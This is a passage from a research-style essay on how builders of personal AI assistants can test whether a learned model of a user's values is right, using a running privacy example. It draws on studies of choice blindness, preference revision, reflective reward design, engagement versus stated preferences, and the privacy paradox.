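People can also accept an answer as their own when they had chosen the opposite. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph instead. Most people failed to notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

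People might be more likely to notice a reversed answer about religion or family, because choosing between strangers' faces matters little. But a location setting may be closer in importance to the faces than to religion. If an app displayed "You prefer to share with friends" after Dana had chosen the opposite, she might accept it and even think of a reason, which would sound sincere because she would believe it.

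The PhD student's agreement with the model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was right. To guard against this, an assistant can record Dana's answer before showing her its own answer or any explanation, then show her the explanation and ask again. The builder can compare the two answers to see how much the explanation changed hers, and Dana can check what she originally said.

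Yun and colleagues had participants choose a chart before they knew which was which or had read the model's reasons. But participants had already explored a map of their conversations earlier in the interview, along with the model's explanations, and had learned which of the answers given in their name came from their chats.

Explanations are still worth including, because they showed several participants that they had misunderstood a survey question and let others see exactly where the model had gone wrong. The explanations did harm only when they replaced the participant's own view. It may help to give reasons for and against each inference, as Yun and colleagues suggest, and to show the messages it was based on.

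Asking again after a delay catches answers that Dana accepted only because they were in front of her. The assistant should list the answer options in a new order and not remind her of her earlier answer. Some answers will change anyway, so if 20% of her answers usually change over a month and 30% of those she gave after reading an explanation change, only the extra 10 percentage points count against the explanations.

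### A learned model or explicit rules

A person can also compare two profiles that are both meant to represent her, rather than comparing one with a deliberately wrong profile. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people build models of their own views that would vote on their behalf to set policy for their community. *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making* (2020) describes how each participant made two models. A machine-learning program produced one from the participant's choices between pairs of options, and the other consisted of explicit rules whose parameters the participant set directly. Participants could then compare the two and choose which should represent them.

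With the first method, Dana would choose between many pairs of situations, such as sharing her location with friends at a concert or staying private at home. With the second, she would set her own weights, say 0.5 for privacy and 0.3 for pleasure. The learned model might capture trade-offs she makes but can't describe, but it would also copy any mistakes in her choices. The explicit rules would express what she thinks she does or should do.

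The useful cases are those where the two models make different decisions, since her choice of model matters only there. She can look at each decision and judge which she prefers, which is easier than rating a list of weights. She also has a reason to choose carefully, because she knows the model she chooses will act for her.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models they built represented their own beliefs. This confidence matters for getting people to accept a system's decisions, but it doesn't show that the models were accurate. People may trust a model partly because they worked on it. A builder could test this by showing Dana unlabeled decisions from her own model and someone else's and seeing which she prefers.

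### What a correction means

When Dana moves privacy above pleasure in her profile, she may be correcting a wrong conclusion the assistant drew about her, and the assistant should then raise the weight on privacy. But she may instead have disliked the word the assistant used, or wanted to look different from how she is.

Wrong inferences are often easy to identify from the evidence behind them. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model predicted that one participant would rate the importance of being wealthy 2 out of 6, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He rated it 5. Another participant rated caring about nature 6, but the model predicted 2 because it did not link nature to what he had said about meditation. In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, one participant traced a false statement about her interests to a phishing email. In such cases, the builder should change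 the weight and stop the system from using that kind of evidence in the same way, or the mistake will return.

Other disagreements come from wording. One of Yun and colleagues' participants wanted society to be energetic, but hesitated to agree that she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because it might make her sound like a Republican. Another had told the chatbot that she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She gave herself 3, because she didn't much care what other people thought of her. The model had detected a real but private feeling and misclassified it as concern for her public image. The profile needs a different description here, since changing the weight would not fix the error.

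People also correct descriptions that are accurate but unwelcome. One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' second study said of statements about their abilities, "I'd hide [them], honestly. Even if they were true!" Someone in the email study called a statement "not wrong per se" but found it weird to see in writing. Participants in that study could skip statements that violated their privacy, and they flagged 7 of the 180 from the full system. Counting every deletion or refusal as an error would lead the system to discard accurate information, while ignoring them would let it keep information that people didn't want it to have.

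People's questionnaire answers can reflect the same wish to be seen differently. The PhD student thought that people sometimes answered surveys in ways that made themselves feel better. Another participant said that he smoothed off the edges when he filled in a survey, and that a conversation kept more of the nuance. If Dana puts privacy first because she would like to be a more private person, her correction may describe her past behaviour inaccurately but still express something she wants. It would be presumptuous for the assistant to discard it as a mistake.

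To find out which kind of correction it has received, the assistant can ask Dana separately whether the statement is false or true but badly worded, whether she would still change it if nobody else could ever see it, whether the assistant may keep the statement, and whether the correction should change what the assistant does next Friday. If she says that the ranking was false and that the assistant should now keep her location private unless she asks, the builder has good reason to change the weights. If she only wants "pleasure" replaced by "time with friends", the weights can stay the same.

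The right response is harder to determine if Dana wants her profile to put privacy first but still wants the assistant to share her location every Friday. She may have been thinking of her employer and advertisers when she corrected the ranking, and of her friends when she answered about Friday. If so, one ranking can't describe her, and the assistant needs separate weights for each group. But if she had her friends in mind both times, the profile on her screen would no longer match the weights the assistant acts on. The assistant should tell her this, or she might think her correction had changed its behaviour.

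## Letting people reflect and revise before the model is scored

Dana can approve a profile of herself without noticing that it conflicts with her other judgements, and people often accept profiles that are wrong. A builder can show her where her own answers conflict, let her decide which one to give up, and then score the value model against her revised answers. This is an improvement only if the revised answers are closer to what she cares about. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on risky choices, where researchers have studied such revisions since the 1960s.

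### A cycle among three privacy settings

Suppose Dana's app has three location settings. "Exact" shows her friends where she is, "area" shows them only the neighbourhood, and "off" shows them nothing. Her assistant asks her to compare them two at a time. She picks exact over area, because knowing the neighbourhood doesn't help anyone find her. She picks area over off, because it gives away little and friends can still see that she's nearby. She picks off over exact, because exact reveals which building she is in. Each answer is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking fits all three. She can remove the cycle by reversing any one answer.

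| Choice Dana reverses | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact over area | Area, off, exact |
| Area over off | Off, exact, area |
| Off over exact | Exact, area, off |

Each repair puts a different setting first. The three resulting rankings are equally consistent, so consistency can't determine which one is Dana's. If an assistant repaired the cycle without asking her, say by discarding her latest answer, it would in effect be choosing the setting for her. Dana can also keep all three answers and reject transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

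A cycle can also happen by chance. Under the logistic formula, someone who values the three settings equally will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles. If her totals for the settings are 4, 5 and 6, she will still produce one about 13% of the time. The assistant should therefore repeat the three questions before it asks Dana to resolve the cycle.

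### Reading arguments about a rule

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a 1968 study by MacCrimmon in which business executives made choices, read arguments for and against five rules of rational choice, and then discussed the rules with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the rules, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives.

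Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, used written arguments instead. One of their problems came from the economist Maurice Allais. In its best-known form, a person draws one of 100 tickets and chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
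| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, which offers a much larger prize than C at nearly the same odds. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as B, and the same under C as D. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under the independence axiom, tickets that pay the same either way should not affect the choice, so anyone who takes A should also take C. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended a version of this axiom, reversed one of his own preferences because of it and called this correcting an error.

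In Slovic and Tversky's first experiment, people made their choices, read arguments about them, and then chose again. Few changed their answers, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. In the second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most followed the rule. A builder who gives Dana arguments to settle one conflict could therefore create another, between the argument she finds better and the choice she makes.

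It is also hard to know why people in the first experiment kept their answers. They may have understood the rule and rejected it, or never seen how it applied to their choices.

### Showing the conflict without an argument

Benjamin and colleagues let people revise inconsistent choices without giving them arguments. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices described the same investments in two ways, for example as a chain of two 50–50 chances and as a single set of 25% and 50% chances. If a student's answers differed, the program showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. She could keep her answers, change either one, or swap them. If her answers formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the program gave her the option of ranking the choices.

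The main results come from 237 students who repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. They made their answers match in 46% of the inconsistent pairs they saw, and ranked the options in 73% of the cycles. Between their first answers and the end of the second session, inconsistencies fell from 22% to 8% of those possible, and cycles from 38% to 5%.

The students' revisions leaned slightly towards riskier investments. According to a statistical model in the same paper, random errors had pushed some students towards safer choices than they wanted, and revising reduced those errors. The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70%, with no clear change in average risk aversion.

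If Dana's revised answers contain less random error than her first ones, they are easier to predict, so a model's score may rise even though it has no more information about her. The builder should therefore score the simple baselines against the revised answers too, and check whether the model's lead over them has grown.

Reflection didn't help students follow one rule, which says that a choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether the person turned down a safe option earlier. They broke it about 14% of the time at both the start and the end. If they had been revising only to look consistent, they would probably have fixed these violations too.

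When students explained why they had revised an inconsistent pair, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38% of the time that "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the rule because they think deliberation helped students understand their own preferences. But the second explanation could also be literally true. A model that predicted Dana's original answer was wrong if she had misread the question, but if the questions changed what she wanted, the model was right about her when she first answered.

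### Letting people give up the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked which rules people wanted to follow. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence, using coloured circles to stand for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants could either let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their winnings. On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule.

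Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many of which tend to lead people to break the rules. They broke a rule 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The program then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

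The researchers also included an "opposite" of each rule, designed to be unappealing. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. A later online study with 500 people tested only independence and its opposite. The table shows what participants did about each conflict. The row for all six opposites adds up to 99% because of rounding.

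| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

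In the laboratory, participants who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices. In an earlier draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. The published article is more cautious, which seems right, since people changed their choices to fit the rule in slightly under half of the conflicts.

The results also differ widely between rules. Independence is the rule behind Allais's problem, and participants left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. The results for this rule are closer to Slovic and Tversky's than the overall 47% is. The results for transitivity are more relevant to Dana's cycle and more encouraging, though they cover only 41 conflicts.

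Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%. An assistant should probably ask Dana about one or two conflicts at a time.

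The user should also be free to leave a conflict unresolved. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study declined to rank the options in a cycle, 46% of their explanations were that they didn't know what they preferred, and 15% were that the options were equally good. A ranking they were forced to give would have meant very little.

### Pressure to look consistent

Dana might change an answer because she is embarrassed to have contradicted herself. Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of answers that already matched, to try to measure the effect of simply being asked to reconsider. The students changed these only 1.9% of the time, which shows that the question alone rarely leads people to change their answers. But matching answers gave the students no contradiction to be embarrassed about, so this test doesn't rule out embarrassment as a reason for changing answers that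 conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check, because they also confront people with a contradiction. If people changed their choices just to agree with whatever rule they had selected, they should have done so as often for the opposites as for the original rules. In the laboratory, they did so much less often for the opposites (20% compared with 47%). Only about 11% of participants selected each opposite, and these people may have been unusually confused. But participants who selected both a rule and its opposite still changed their choices to fit the rule more often (40% of conflicts) than to fit the opposite (19%).

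The gap disappeared online, where participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite equally often. They may have paid less attention than people in the laboratory, and those who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to select the opposite. Dana may be inattentive too, since she would be answering her assistant on a phone, perhaps while doing something else. A change she makes to fit a rule is good evidence for that rule only if she wouldn't have made a similar change to fit a bad one.

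Who revises may also matter. Online participants who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. Those who scored above average changed their choices 27% of the time and gave up the rule 30% of the time. Mongin (2019) argues that a rule gains authority when it is endorsed by people whose reflective judgements show them to be rational. The test identifies such people only crudely, but those who did well on it did not clearly favour independence.

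### How the question suggests a repair

The way a researcher presents a conflict can favour one side of it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes all involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck taught participants the rules before showing them their conflicts. Benjamin and colleagues never stated a rule, but students could have guessed from the question that their answers ought to match.

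Dana's assistant could easily steer her answer by how it words the question. She says privacy comes first, but she shared her location on seven evenings out of ten. The assistant could ask, "You care most about privacy, so shall I turn sharing off?" or "You usually share, so shall I give privacy less weight?" Both questions draw on the same facts, but each suggests a different change. A neutral question would show her the ranking and the record together and let her change either, both or neither.

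The assistant's choice of which conflicts to show her can bias her revisions, even if it words every question neutrally. Suppose it tells her about every evening when she shared despite putting privacy first, but never about the evenings when she stayed private and missed friends she had wanted to see. Her revisions would then drift towards privacy. The assistant could avoid this by picking at random from all the conflicts it has found.

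### When reflection makes an answer worse

Thinking about reasons can also make judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than students who didn't. The result shows that looking for reasons can change people's ratings, but it doesn't prove that the students became worse at knowing their own taste, because experts can't tell a student which jam she enjoys.

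Benjamin and colleagues' review of related research suggests that the effect of explaining one's reasoning depends on the task. Explaining helps with typical classroom maths problems but can hurt decisions based on feeling. In two studies of risky choices, writing down reasons reduced or removed the effect of describing the same outcomes as "lives saved" or "lives lost". But Benjamin and colleagues say it is unclear when writing down reasons makes risky choices a better guide to what people want.

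Dana may find it easier to explain why she dislikes companies selling her data than why she enjoys running into a friend unexpectedly. If she has to justify each answer, she may give privacy more weight because it is easier to defend. To check, the assistant could ask her to give reasons for some answers, and elsewhere ask her only to choose between two concrete evenings. If privacy gains weight only when she has to explain herself, the builder shouldn't assume her explained answers are the better ones.

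### Whether revisions last

If people revise an answer only to end an awkward moment, the revision shouldn't last. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, students averaged 1.1 cycles in their first answers and 0.1 after revising them. When they began again two to four weeks later, they averaged 0.8. Most of them now faced different sums of money, so they hadn't simply gone back to their old answers, but resolving the first cycles had done little to prevent new ones.

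Across the study's two sessions, students' first answers matched 68.1% of the time and their revised answers matched 72.2% of the time. Among students who saw the same sums in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. These gains are evidence that students' answers were converging. But they were small compared with the drop in cycles within a session, so the new consistency largely didn't carry over from one session to the other.

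Asking Dana again after a delay can also test how she repaired her cycle. Suppose she ranked area first. If she ranks it first again a month later, the builder has better grounds for using that ranking to score the model. If she ranks exact first instead, her repair may have been arbitrary, and the assistant should keep asking her which setting she wants.

### Reflective dialogue with a language model

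A language model can lead a person through this kind of reflection without lotteries or formal rules. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that does this and then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf. They first described the system in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), which reports the same 30 participants and main results, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

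In the first of two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to teach the system what they meant by respectful behaviour. Each participant explained whether the agent had been respectful in a few examples. The language model then listed possible reasons for her verdicts, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and other things to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage. She replied, and could go back and explain the examples again. Finally, the system prompted her to respond to an example for which its prediction was uncertain.

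The record of this conversation became her individual reward model, a program that scores an agent's behaviour so the agent can learn from the scores. A language model read the whole conversation and judged whether the agent was respectful, by her definition, in 20 new examples. It scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%.

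In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The reflective version was right 65% of the time and the non-reflective version 53%. With so few people, the 12-point gain is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79%. The dialogue was less accurate but took people less effort, because it needed only six examples. The system used older GPT models, and newer ones might do better.

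Participants gave the ground-truth labels themselves, just after the dialogue. According to the 2024 paper, the non-reflective version used only what participants had written before they reflected. If the dialogue changed someone's definition of respect, the scoring favored the reflective version, which had access to the new definition, and penalized the non-reflective version for accurately describing the old one.

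Some participants probably did change their definitions. In interviews, several people in the apple study said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. But only seven of the 21, and one of the nine in the car study, went back to explain their examples again, so changed definitions may not account for the whole gain. The reflective version also had more text from each person, which could have helped even if nobody changed their mind.

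Researchers could separate these explanations by having participants label the same examples before the dialogue, just after it and a few weeks later. A control group could have an equally long conversation in which the system asked questions but suggested nothing. Suppose the reflective model matched 68% of the labels people gave just after the dialogue, but only 60% of those they gave before it and a few weeks later. Most of its gain would have come from a temporary change caused by the dialogue. If it still matched 68% a few weeks later, and did clearly better than the control group's model, the reflection would have produced definitions that people kept. Researchers could then use the labels from before the dialogue to tell whether people had held those definitions all along or had adopted them from the system.

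## Cases where choices, regret and endorsement disagree

Dana shares her location on seven evenings out of ten, regrets four of those seven, and says that privacy comes first. Knowing why these differ helps a builder decide which to believe. Some disagreements come from mistakes, and others occur because each test measures something different. Studies of social media, life decisions and privacy have applied two or more standards to the same people, and their results suggest which explanations to check.

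### What Twitter users engage with and what they want

Twitter, now called X, ranks tweets by predicting what each user will engage with. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as a revealed preference, but people also reply to tweets that make them angry.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 American users with what those users said they wanted. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then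 read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. Both differences are small, but a company that looked only at the overall rating would miss the lower rating for political tweets. Participants also judged the people who wrote the political tweets the algorithm chose to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

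The study compared people's stated preferences with a ranking designed to predict engagement. It didn't track each participant's clicks and replies. The evidence that the algorithm makes people spend more time on Twitter comes from the company's experiments on other users. So the results don't show that any particular participant engaged with the tweets she said she didn't want.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by her stated preferences and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the person's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

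In an earlier study of Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group than ranking by engagement did. That study defined groups by race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. A builder therefore can't assume that engagement reflects impulse and that stated preferences reflect fairer, more considered judgement. However, users in Milli and colleagues' study chose from only twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from the other side.

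### Choosing the option they expect to make them less happy

Twitter's algorithm doesn't measure what users would choose on reflection. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 patients, students and other adults in the United States, using 13 hypothetical scenarios. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about 6. Respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

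On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. In some choices, the exceptions ran mostly in one direction. Among students, 23% would take a better-paid job even though they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1% did the reverse. Between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career, 35% would choose the practical career despite expecting it to make them less happy, compared with 3% the other way. Between an apple and an orange, only 5% of students chose the one they expected to make them less happy, which gives a rough idea of how often people contradict themselves by mistake.

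The researchers asked the students whether any such contradictions were mistakes, and only 7% said yes. Many explained that they were giving up some of their own happiness for family and friends, or for long-term success. A builder who treated expected happiness as the ground truth would mark these choices as errors, even though most of the students stood by them.

Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of choice. Across ten student scenarios, it explained 38% of the variation in people's answers, and adding 11 other considerations, such as sense of purpose and social status, raised this only to 41%. In the career decision, however, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%. A value model that tracks only happiness would therefore do worst on the career decision, which is one of the decisions that matter most.

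The students' other answers show that several standards can conflict over one decision. Only 7% called their contradictions mistakes, but 23% thought they would regret them. The researchers also asked many of the patients and students which option they would *want* themselves to choose, which is closer to endorsement. This differed from the option they thought they would choose in 28% of cases. Choice and expected happiness differed less often, in about 15% of cases among the patients and 22% among the students.

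These were hypothetical choices and predicted regrets, so the percentages may not carry over to real decisions. Asking the same people about both happiness and choice may also have exaggerated the gap. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, compared with 7.4 points when different people answered each.

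The wording of the happiness question also matters. Patients' choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with their expected happiness 17% of the time. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), a later study of 561 US medical students and their choices of residency. The trade-offs implied by life satisfaction were closer to the students' choices than those implied by feelings of happiness. Asking Dana whether she enjoyed Friday evening could therefore produce more disagreement with her choices than asking whether sharing makes her more satisfied with her life.

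### Privacy concern and disclosure

Dana's conflict between what she says about privacy and what she does is common, and is known as the privacy paradox. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied it while thousands of MIT students were getting digital wallets, software for holding digital currency. Students said they cared about privacy, but small incentives sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomised the order of the featured wallets. The order affected which wallet students adopted, often in sharp contrast with their stated privacy preferences.

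Because the order was random, students who saw a particular wallet first can't have valued privacy less, on average, than those who saw another first, so the order changed their choices without any difference in their values. A model trained on these choices without accounting for the order would represent some effects of the page layout as the students' values.

Some people conclude from such results that privacy isn't worth much to the people who give it away. Others reply that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want because biases and manipulation distort it. The law professor Solove (2021) argues that the paradox is a mistake. People in these studies decide whether to risk revealing particular data in a particular setting, while their stated concern is about privacy in general. Their decisions therefore don't show how much they value privacy in general.

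Dana's logistic formula can express his objection. Suppose a friend asks which neighbourhood she is in. Telling him lowers her privacy by one point, raises her pleasure by four and doesn't affect her security. With a weight of 0.5 on privacy and 0.3 on pleasure, she loses 0.5 and gains 1.2, so the formula gives a 0.67 probability that she will tell him. She can put privacy first and still reveal something without contradicting herself, because she loses little privacy.

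Solove's objection is a good reason not to infer how much Dana values privacy in general from one disclosure. But it doesn't explain why the order of a list changes which wallet students adopt. The view that circumstances distort behaviour explains this more convincingly, though the order effect alone doesn't show that every disclosure was a mistake.

Athey and colleagues found that explaining the privacy trade-offs didn't make students less likely to go against their stated preferences. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offers a possible reason. In an online field experiment, he tested whether such decisions come from temptation or from a rational response to uncertainty, and concluded that uncertainty about the risk drives them. Dana can learn from an explanation which company will receive her location and still not know how likely that is to harm her. If Cofone is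 right, her choices partly reflect a guess about how much privacy she is losing, and a builder who treats that guess as accurate will misjudge her weights.

### Recommendations that count the option not taken

An assistant could try to prevent regret by comparing each suggestion with what else the user could do. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, designed a recommender for outings that does this. It estimates the net benefit of each place, which is the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there in time and money. The regret of recommending a place k is then

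regret(k) = (highest net benefit of any available place) − (net benefit of k)

Suppose Dana would get 8 points of enjoyment from a popular restaurant across town but lose 6 to travel, while she would get 5 from a nearby café and lose 1. The restaurant's net benefit is 2 and the café's is 4, so the regret from choosing the restaurant is 2. A standard recommender might still suggest the restaurant because it is popular and Dana has liked similar places. A system that allows a regret of at most 1 would drop the restaurant and suggest the café. If no place met that limit, the system would make no suggestion and leave the choice to her.

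Uğurel and Yabe also tried a rule that recommends a place only if its net benefit is likely enough to be zero or more. The restaurant could pass this test, since 2 is above zero, even though Dana would be better off at the café. The rule prevents outings that would be worse than staying in, but it doesn't compare one outing with another.

This is technical regret, and it can differ from what Dana would feel. The paper describes it as a comparison with the best option the user would have found alone, but its formula uses the best place in the whole set. If a concert Dana has never heard of had a net benefit of 6, the restaurant's regret would rise from 2 to 4, but she wouldn't feel sorry about missing the concert unless someone told her about it.

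The researchers tested their rules on 250 simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a real person would have had without a recommendation. The system learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60.

| Recommender | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Travellers worse off than when choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
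| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | Not applicable |
| Standard ranking | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Standard ranking with a limit on regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The limit on regret helped, but less than the paper claims. The paper reports that its rules reduced the share of travellers who were worse off by roughly 30%, but the share fell from 39.7% to 31.3%, a reduction of about 21%. It also says that the rules closed about two-thirds of the gap in net benefit between the standard ranking and perfect knowledge, but on these figures the best rule closed 53% of it.

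The simulation can't show that real people would feel less regret, because the researchers wrote the formula that calculates how much travellers benefit, and the recommender estimates that same quantity. In the last row of the table, the system knew the travellers' preferences perfectly but still left more than a quarter of them worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic. An assistant that knew Dana's weights exactly would also sometimes recommend options she regretted.

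### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The table below lists three patterns a builder might see, with their likely causes and a check that could help tell the causes apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted the choice, but the person regrets it | Temptation, a false belief or bad luck | Ask what she wants some hours before she decides, and afterwards ask whether she had the facts right |
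| She endorses an option but doesn't choose it | Aspiration, cost or habit | Make the option easier to choose, or make it the default for a while |
| She chooses an option and doesn't regret it, but disowns it | Adaptation or shame | Ask whether she would start doing it today, and whether she would give the same ranking in private |

Dana's record could show all three patterns. The pleasure-first weights predict that she will share, and she regrets sharing on four evenings. She endorses putting privacy first but shares anyway on seven evenings. On the three of those seven that she doesn't regret, she might still say that sharing so freely isn't like her.

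To check for temptation, the assistant could ask her at noon which setting she wants that evening. If she usually says "private" at noon, shares at nine and regrets it the next day, temptation is a plausible cause. But she may have had a good reason to change her mind, such as an unexpected invitation, so the assistant should also ask what happened in between.

The assistant could check for the effects of habit and small inconveniences with an experiment like the wallet one. With Dana's permission, it could turn sharing on by default on ten randomly chosen evenings and off by default on ten others. Suppose she shares on nine evenings when it is on by default and on five when it is off. The default would account for about four evenings in ten. If she instead shared equally often under both defaults, her privacy-first ranking would look more like an aspiration, or a view about privacy in general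 that doesn't apply to her friends.

For the three evenings she doesn't regret, the assistant could ask whether she would turn sharing on today if she had never used it. If she says no, she may only have got used to it. If she says yes, and puts pleasure first when she is sure nobody else will see her answer, she was probably embarrassed to admit how much she enjoys being found.

Some disagreements will remain after every check. The students who chose a practical career over a happier one often had reasons, and more accurate answers wouldn't have made their choices match their expected happiness. Dana may similarly accept some regret in order to see her friends.

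### Combining the tests

A builder can treat Dana's values as unobserved, and her choices, regrets and endorsements as three imperfect measurements of them, instead of declaring one of the tests correct. Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology, this way, treating each answer or action as imperfect evidence.

Suppose either the privacy-first or the pleasure-first weights are right, and the builder starts with even odds. Suppose also that right weights pass each test 80% of the time and wrong weights fail it 80% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds in favor of a set of weights by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each failure divides them by 4. The privacy-first weights fail on Dana's choices but pass on her regrets and her endorsement, so their odds of being right are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80.

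This calculation treats the three tests as independent, so that once we know which weights are right, an error in one test doesn't make an error in another more likely. But Dana's regret and her endorsement may share a source of error. For example, an alarming article about location data may have made her both regret sharing and put privacy first. If the two passes have the same cause, they count only once. The odds are then 4 ÷ 4, or even, and the probability is 0.50.

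The overlap may also be partial. Suppose that her endorsement repeats her regret half the time and is an independent test the other half. Weights that passed the first test would then pass the second 90% of the time if they are right and 60% of the time if they are wrong, so the second pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the final probability is 0.60.

Shared errors are a realistic problem. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, one false claim by the chatbot could lead to both a purchase and an immediate high rating, so counting these as two signs of good advice could count the same error twice. To make Dana's tests more independent, a builder could look for regret in what she does, such as turning sharing off halfway through an evening, instead of relying on two answers to questions about privacy.

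The builder also needs a way to estimate the 80% figure. If the tests are independent, the builder can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree across many users, but only with some other reason to trust at least one of them. Two tests that are each 80% accurate will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. Two tests that are each 20% accurate will also agree 68% of the time. So if every pair of tests agrees 68% of the time, the builder can't tell from agreement alone whether the tests usually identify the right weights or the wrong ones.

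### An anchor signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give a worked example of how to supply that reason. They wanted to use behaviour such as clicks and replies to estimate whether Twitter users valued the tweets in their notifications. To connect this behaviour to value, they chose an anchor, a signal whose relation to value they assumed. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed a user never presses on a notification she values.

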